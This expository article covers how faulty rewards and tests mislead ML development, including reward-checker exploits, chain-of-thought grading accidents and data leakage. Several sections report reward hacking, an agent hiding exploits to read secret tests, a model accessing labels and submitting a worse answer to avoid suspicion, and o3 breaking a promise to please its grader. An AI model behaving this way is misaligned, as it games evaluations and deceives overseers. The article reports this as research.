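In the first run, the model learned to repeat its instructions, which included the phrase, over and over without giving an answer. In the third run, the phrase was rarer and tended to appear with wrong answers, so the model stopped using it before learning to exploit the checker's error. Its final accuracy was about what training with a correct checker would have produced.

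The checker's error rate at the start of training does not predict how well the model will learn. Suppose that 5% of wrong answers contain the accepted phrase at first and the checker has no false negatives. The false-positive rate a is then 0.05, the false-negative rate b is 0, and J = 1 − a − b is 0.95. Once every answer contains the phrase, a is 1 and J is 0. A model can also learn from a checker whose J starts low. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so b was close to 1 at the start and J was close to 0, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. Another checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value. Accepting only those on one side of the true value lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the trained models were less accurate.

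The researchers could separate the causes cleanly because they used simple sums and planted the errors themselves. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A model can exploit an error only if it sometimes writes the output that triggers it. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the models did not exploit the error.

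Models also exploit reward errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run graded by a language model in which 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became only the words "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Other unplanned errors do little harm. One set of programming tests passed some incorrect programs, which raised the training score by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged.

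The simplest way to detect an exploited error is to score some of the model's outputs with a second, more reliable checker and see whether the two scores diverge. In one study in the review, the scores diverged near step 450. The second checker can also be used in training. Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct checker at every tenth step mostly removed the damage from "Certainly", but doing the same for "python" required using it at every second step. A team that could run a reliable checker that often might simply use it throughout.

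Developers can also have a language model read the training outputs and look for exploits. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of such a monitor for Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor detected about 90% of known exploits often enough for the company to rate them a severe issue, but it did not reliably detect one in which the model being trained stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

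### Improvement from random rewards

A held-out benchmark with correct answers would have exposed the "python" model at once, but benchmark scores can also improve when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Right and wrong answers were equally likely to be rewarded, so J was 0 and the formula predicts no learning. Their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

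A team whose checker had failed completely could therefore have seen almost three quarters of the improvement that a working checker would have given. The flat training score would have been a clue to the failure, but the benchmark result would have made the method look effective. Gupta and Joshi report that models from other families, Llama and OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gain largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

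Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far an update can move the probability of each token (a word or part of one). With a limit of 20%, once a token's probability is more than 20% above where it started, only low scores still have an effect, and they pull it down. Once it is more than 20% below, only high scores have an effect, and they pull it up. Between the limits, random scores cancel out on average, so the net effect comes only from these two pulls.

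For a token that starts with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pulls roughly balance. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward pull is left. Random scores therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in code. If such a habit tends to produce right answers, strengthening it raises accuracy even though the reward provides no information.

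Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test questions, a leak that also inflates scores in ordinary supervised learning. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a more recent benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 questions.

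Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Training on these with correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. They attributed this to clipping, since memorised answers consist of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that such training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

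Part of the apparent gain was only the model getting used to the official chat format. Untrained Qwen did much worse when it received the questions in that format, and its accuracy after training was close to what the untrained model scored without it.

The arithmetic test does not completely isolate the effect of memorised answers, though. The new problems often had long decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues replaced the usual score of 0 or 1 with one that measured how close an answer was to the correct one. A failure might therefore have causes other than the lack of memorised answers.

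Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They suggest that a model that is already fairly accurate before reinforcement learning begins writes few wrong answers, so random scores have few chances to reinforce one. They argue that the clipping effect is too weak to account for the gains. Clipping makes the model's outputs more uniform, but they found that this alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

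*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on two snapshots of OLMo 2 saved during its original training. The earlier snapshot came from the end of general pre-training and the later one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to more selective and task-focused data. In 16 paired runs, the researchers trained both snapshots on the same stored answers to synthetic problems, with the same random scores. On answers written by the earlier snapshot, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On answers written by the later snapshot, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The random scores reinforced the same number of wrong answers for both models, so that number cannot explain the difference in gains.

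In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. They conclude that the prompt brings out abilities the model has but rarely uses, and that random updates sometimes strengthen those abilities.

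The paper's most striking figures come from the best of many runs. One run took the later snapshot from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the 16 runs of that kind gained an average of 4.5 points, as mentioned above. Someone who had only random scores would not know which run to keep.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. Gupta and Joshi leave it unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The results on synthetic problems suggest that memorised test questions are not the whole explanation. Memorisation may still have mattered for Qwen on MATH-500, where the evidence of leaked questions is strongest, and there could be more than one cause.

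The leak affects more than the random-reward experiments. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use Qwen. One of them is the study with inverted scores, which used Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 21.2% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers repeat their training with random rewards as a control and test on problems newer than the model. Only the gain beyond the control's is evidence that the checker contributed.

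### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this habit, which did not look alarming at the time, with faults that show up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric.

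Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern but not why the mentions became more common from one model to the next.

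OpenAI suspected that training was the cause and used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets, which nobody had intended. Like "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments, "goblin" earned extra reward in answers that were otherwise fine, which is probably why no benchmark detected the problem.

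OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded outputs containing the creatures' names became examples for supervised training, and the next model then used those names more readily. A search of the supervised training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

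OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. The paired outputs are good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, because it consists of matching trends and the contents of the training data. OpenAI does not describe a comparison run without the reward.

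### Reasoning text that reward programs should not have read

Users could see the goblins in the answers, but a fault that changes how a model reasons is harder to notice. Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward depended on this text, training could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts from it without changing its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the input to the programs that compute rewards, but in 2026 both disclosed that they had failed to do so.

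Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were graphical computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning but considers some effect plausible. In a test of how often models could carry out a side task without revealing it, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so the test can't show whether the error contributed to the increase.

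Redwood Research, an AI safety group, pointed out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was not the first such incident. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

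The larger error should have been easy to find by looking at the reward programs' inputs. Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random inputs would probably have been enough, provided the reader knew that they should not contain reasoning text. If 8% of inputs contain it, the chance that 100 random ones all lack it is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of samples. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a stored episode and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the program must be reading the reasoning.

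In the same post, Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system that detects the mistake automatically, ran it on past training, and found that graders had read the reasoning of several recent models. The error had therefore gone undetected until after the affected training was over. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5% of trajectories, the full records of the model's attempts at a task.

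Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI investigated whether accidentally grading the models' reasoning had made it less useful for monitoring. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not. A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately exposed the reasoning to graders. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the measured properties of the reasoning did not change substantially.

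Redwood Research mostly agreed that the damage was probably small. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The tests rule out a large effect on the graders but not a small or rare one. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the graders marked it down only in those. That would be 15 in every million trajectories overall, too few to move the average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed signs of this kind at about 3%.

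The review also depended on trust in OpenAI. The company added answers to the most important questions that reviewers raised about a draft, but some of its reassurances still refer to unpublished evidence. Redwood Research writes that the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. Outsiders cannot judge whether such a weak pressure could matter without knowing how much reinforcement learning the models received, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

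## Defects that the test data share with the training data

A held-out benchmark can expose a faulty reward, but not a flaw that its examples share with the training data. Developers usually create the training and test sets by randomly splitting one pool of examples, so a mistake in collecting, cleaning or labelling the pool ends up in both.

A held-out test estimates how often the system is right on further examples from the process that produced its training data. Accuracy in use can be quite different, and a larger test set does not reveal the difference. Suppose a system is right on 95% of examples from that process but only 80% of examples in use. With 1,000 test examples, the typical chance error in the measured accuracy is about 0.7 points. With 100,000 it is about 0.07 points, but the test is still measuring the 95% accuracy, not the 80%.

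### Leakage

Leakage means that training uses information the system will not have once deployed, often information about the test examples. A standard textbook simulation shows how much this can distort a result. It has 50 samples, 25 in each of two classes, and 5,000 features per sample. The features are random numbers unrelated to the class, so every classifier has an error rate of 50% on new samples.

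The analyst first picks the 100 features that correlate best with the class over all 50 samples. The analyst then cross-validates a classifier by splitting the samples into, say, five parts, training it on four, testing it on the fifth and repeating this until each part has been the test part once. The classifier gives each test sample the class of the most similar training sample. The average error over 50 repetitions of the whole simulation is 3%.

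A rough calculation shows that this figure is about right. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the class has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the 100 highest correlations will exceed about 0.29 by chance and average about 0.35. With a correlation of r, the averages of the two classes differ by about 2r standard deviations, or 0.7 here. Over 100 features, the squared distance between two samples is about 180 if they share a class and 220 if not. The sample most similar to a given one therefore nearly always belongs to the same class. This is also true of the test samples, because they were used to choose the features.

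Repeating the selection in every round, using only the four training parts, corrects this and returns the error to about 50%. A first step that ignores the class, such as keeping the features that vary most, can safely use all the samples because it gives the classifier no unfair advantage.

Other kinds of preparation cause the same problem. When one class is rare, analysts often use a method called SMOTE, which creates extra examples between a rare example and one of its near neighbours. If they do this before splitting the data, some of the created training examples lie very close to test examples. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular data set on customers who cancel their phone contracts, reports that this order inflated accuracy with SMOTE but not when the analysts gave the rare class more weight instead. Leakage can also occur when the same people appear in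 both the training and test data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) points out that such leaks often go unnoticed because they cause no visible errors, only unusually high accuracy or very smooth learning curves.

Leakage is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found documented cases affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Later papers still quote those figures, but the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update, in May 2024.

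The total depends heavily on which fields people have audited. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. Of the 41 studies on the list, 20 state how many papers they examined, and together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. That rate can't be applied to science as a whole, because people tend to audit fields where they already suspect trouble. But most fields have had no audit, and *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate.

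Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four. All four had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. In some, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and in one they had used features that stood in for the outcome. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers.

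Test questions can leak into a language model's training data long before anyone runs a test, as MATH-500 questions did with Qwen. Agents can also cause a leak while they work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a check for AI scientist systems, which plan experiments, run them and write up the results. The researchers put random errors into a known share of the test labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect program should score about 90%. With the study's 10,000 test examples, chance would change the score by only about 0.3 points, so a reported 92% would be strong evidence that the system had used the test labels.

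Some agents have deliberately looked for the answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. The paper also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The check with wrong labels only detects scores that are too high, so it would miss such an agent.

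### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not when the system is in use. It raises the held-out score even when analysts keep the training and test examples properly separate, because the cue predicts the label equally well in both sets.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and kept the Indiana University images as an outside test. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

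| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is much higher than the score at either hospital because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we randomly pair an image with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks them correctly 73% of the time, incorrectly 2% of the time, and as a tie 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86.

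The network could have used such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

The pneumonia network scored about the same in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and better than at NIH. Its score of 0.931 on the combined test is misleading because much of it came from comparing images across hospitals. But a second experiment suggests that the shortcut also harms performance at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did worse in Indiana than one trained on balanced data. It did better on the combined test, so a developer with only that test would have chosen it.

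### Models that tie on the held-out test

In the hospital example, using the shortcut improved the held-out score. Sometimes the held-out score doesn't distinguish between models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model the developers get then depends on choices they regard as arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the initial parameters.

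A model with two parameters shows how this works. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, so that x₁ = x₂ in all the collected data, and the correct output is y = x₁. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 is perfect on both the training data and the held-out data. The gradient is the same for both weights, so training moves them by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.1 and 0.3 end at 0.3 and 0.7. If the second sensor then fails and reads zero, the first model gives 70% of the right answer and the second gives 30%. Scores on the collected data can't reveal this difference, because both models give the correct output on all of it.

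D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the held-out test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two models with nearly the same held-out score could score 15% and 25%. The held-out scores would not have helped to identify the better model, because a model's rank on the ordinary photographs was almost unrelated to its rank on the pixelated ones.

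The size of the effect depends on how the pictures are changed. Brightening them produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A larger network that had seen far more pictures before its final training did much better on the pixelated photographs, averaging 55.5%, but its standard deviation there was still 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. The team found a similar pattern in ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs, again identical except for the seed. The models differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test.

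*AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a later review of AI for cancer scans, uses the term underspecification but describes shortcut learning as a more mechanistic explanation of why models fail at new hospitals. The two ideas are compatible, as another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues illustrates. They trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, yet they differed substantially in how far they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The shortcut was available to every model, and the random seed affected how much each one used it.

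### Wrong labels and hidden subgroups

The labels discussed so far have been correct, but in practice another program often produces them. Zech and colleagues had people label 405 radiology reports from Mount Sinai, trained a program on those reports and used it to label the rest. A different program had labelled the NIH images.

Random labelling mistakes lower the measured accuracy but leave the better model ahead. With two classes, if a share e of the test labels is wrong and the model's true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

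a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

With e = 0.05, a perfect model scores 95% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Consistent mistakes are worse. Suppose the labelling program misreads a phrase that radiologists use in follow-up reports, so that 5% of the images have the wrong label, and these images look alike because the patients already have tubes in place. A model can learn this mistake, and it will then score 100% on the held-out test although it is right only 95% of the time. A model that is always right will score 95%, so the test will rank it below the model that learned the mistake.

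A correct label can also be too coarse. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls it hidden stratification when a model does badly on such an unlabelled subgroup, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. An average performance figure can hide these failures, just as it could hide a pedestrian detector's weakness at night.

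In this case the held-out test contains the failures, but they are hard to sort. Developers can ask specialists to label the subgroups, read the errors looking for a pattern, or have a program look for clusters. If the data already include attributes such as age or skin type, developers can compute a score for each group. D'Amour and colleagues did this for ten skin-disease models that differed only in the random seed. For one skin type, which made up a fifth of the test images, accuracy varied between the models by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), though the team treated this as exploratory.

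*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical systems fail do not always match the recorded information available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that these groups may differ in properties of the image signal that no hospital records. It also describes a problem with looking for clusters in a network's internal representation of the images. Training pushes networks to discard irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so the images from a scanner that causes errors may not form a cluster.

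### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

A language model in reinforcement learning can also use the process that scores it as a cue. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward checker, a program that scores an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. As long as graders reward what the developers want, a reward-seeking model gives the same outputs as a model that follows the developers' intentions, so new test tasks do not distinguish them.

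Reading a model's reasoning sometimes helps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model that was supposed to give a random odd number. It noticed a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned about it and answered 4. But a model can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Testing a model by stating a grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because capable models may suspect a test and give the answer they think the testers want to see.

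The team's method, published in July 2026, changes the model's beliefs by further training. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python language) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compute

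gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops).

If the shares are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

The documents need to include the preferences of two parties. In early trials with only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. The size of the change in the model's use of comprehensions therefore did not show whom it was trying to please.

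To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party the model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the original gpt-oss-120b did already favour the grader. But a measurement biased towards the grader would produce the same error, so the better evidence is that training to please users moved the gaps in the users' direction. The method also gave sensible results on models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

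They then applied it to four snapshots of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on some sets and doubtful on others.

The most worrying result comes from a task that involves honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish the job without it. The new documents for one copy of the model stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while the leadership wanted honesty, and those for the other copy stated the reverse.

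| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. It might therefore have received an excellent score on an ordinary honesty test with a grader it recognised. The early and late snapshots showed a similar difference on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. The results are not direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which had more training, and the method measures reward-seeking only on the kinds of task that the researchers try.

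### Data from outside the collection process

Data collected independently, at other sites and by other methods, can expose many of these flaws. The review of cancer scans calls independent testing at several hospitals a "non-negotiable minimum standard". For example, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained Covid-19 detectors in the way that was usual at the time, with Covid images taken largely from figures in scientific papers and Covid-negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that even the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve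 as shortcuts and harm performance on outside data.

Test set size is a practical limit. The Indiana set contained 3,807 images but only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the network's AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That range is wide enough to matter to a hospital deciding whether to use the network.

A drop in the score can also have causes other than shortcuts. People had labelled the Indiana images, while programs had labelled those from the other two hospitals, so the labelling could explain some of the difference. To test for other causes in their own study, DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and, separately, counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it. The drop remained in both cases, which makes shortcuts the most likely cause.

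If performance does not drop on outside data, the result is harder to interpret, because those data may contain the same shortcut. The Covid networks used the patient's position in the picture, and that cue carried over to the Spanish images. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both collections, which would help wherever Covid was more common in one sex. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that even the half of the performance that remained was partly due to shortcuts. To test a suspected cue directly, they swapped the small left and right markers between images with and without Covid, and the predictions shifted accordingly. Such a test is more conclusive than data from a new hospital, but it can only check cues that researchers already suspect.

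Because of underspecification, the result of an outside test applies only to the model tested. If the developers retrain with another seed, the new model may match the old one on the held-out test but behave differently on images from an unfamiliar camera, so they would have to repeat the outside test after every retraining. Once they use the outside data to choose between models, those data become part of the development process.

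It is not obvious what would count as outside data for a reward-seeking language model. New tasks from a new source still come with a grader, or with something the model may take for one, and the model can try to satisfy that grader too. Højmark and colleagues had to change the model's beliefs instead, which meant retraining 36 copies of each o3 snapshot for the programming-style tests alone. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer lets them train it.

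## Where requirements, coverage and proof fall short for learned components

Besides looking at test scores, engineers who build safety-critical software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, repair faults one module at a time and sometimes prove that a program can never do a particular thing. These methods work because programmers gave each part of the program a purpose, which nobody does for the individual parameters of a neural network. Researchers have therefore had to adapt the methods or look for substitutes.

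### Tracing requirements

Aviation has one of the strictest forms of tracing. Under DO-178C, the guidance authorities use to approve aircraft software, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must remove or justify any code that no requirement calls for.

Even the pedestrian detector with two parameters, w and b, is hard to trace in this way. It classifies an object as a pedestrian when the height-to-width ratio x is greater than −b/w. Suppose the detector must recognise a crouching child with x = 1.4 and must not mistake a tall van with x = 1.2 for a pedestrian. With w = 4 and b = −5.2, the boundary is at 1.3 and the detector meets both requirements. If b falls to −6, the boundary moves to 1.5 and the detector misses the child. If b rises to −4.4, the boundary moves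 to 1.1 and the detector classifies the van as a pedestrian. Changing w to 3.5 causes the first failure, and changing it to 4.5 causes the second. Each parameter helps to implement both requirements, so an engineer cannot assign either parameter to a single requirement.

In a large network, millions of parameters contribute to each answer, and each parameter contributes to answers about very different pictures. The backward check therefore fails too. If a network has learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, a reviewer could not find this unrequested function by looking for parameters without a requirement.

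*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the DO-178C objectives one by one for a system that reads airport signs. The target is level C, the middle of five levels of criticality. The paper treats the trained networks themselves as the low-level requirements, which are normally detailed descriptions that programmers turn into code. Engineers can then test whether the installed code computes what the networks define. This helps catch ordinary programming errors, but any mistake the networks learned becomes part of the requirements. The paper also concludes that the traceability problem makes it practically infeasible to directly identify requirements added by the networks' design.

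Kuwajima and colleagues propose using test data as the requirements. Engineers can then trace "recognise pedestrians at night" to a set of night-time pictures and a target score, but still not to the part of the network that does the recognising.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's structure the tests have exercised. The simplest version, statement coverage, is the share of statements that ran at least once. DO-178C requires it from level C upwards. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, it also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

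Suppose a car should brake if an object is a pedestrian and is either close or approaching fast, but the programmer has written "and" in place of "or". A single test in which all three conditions are true runs every statement and gives the right answer. Four tests that satisfy MC/DC would find the mistake:

| Pedestrian | Close | Approaching fast | Car should brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
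| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the object is a pedestrian, the first and third only in whether it is close, and the last two only in whether it is approaching fast. The faulty program fails to brake in the first and last rows.

Now take a small network that classifies objects by the same ratio x. It has two hidden neurons, units that each compute one intermediate number:

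h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

output = h₁ − 3h₂

The program reports a pedestrian if the output is above 0.5 and a vehicle otherwise. One loop computes both neurons, as in most network code. The output is 1 for x = 2 and 0 for x = 0.5, and the program classifies both inputs correctly. Together, the two inputs run every line. They also satisfy MC/DC, because each decision in the code has a single condition that has been both true and false.

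But an adult standing side-on might be 1.8 metres tall and 0.45 metres wide, so x = 4. Then h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1, the output is 0, and the program reports a vehicle. It makes this mistake for everyone with x above 3.75. The fault lies in the parameters, and the code would be the same whatever their values. Full code coverage therefore provides equally little evidence about a network whether it has been trained well, badly or not at all. *Runway Sign Classifier* excludes the code coverage of its networks from its scope because the measure is not representative.

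### Counting neurons instead of lines

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In most of the systems they examined, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

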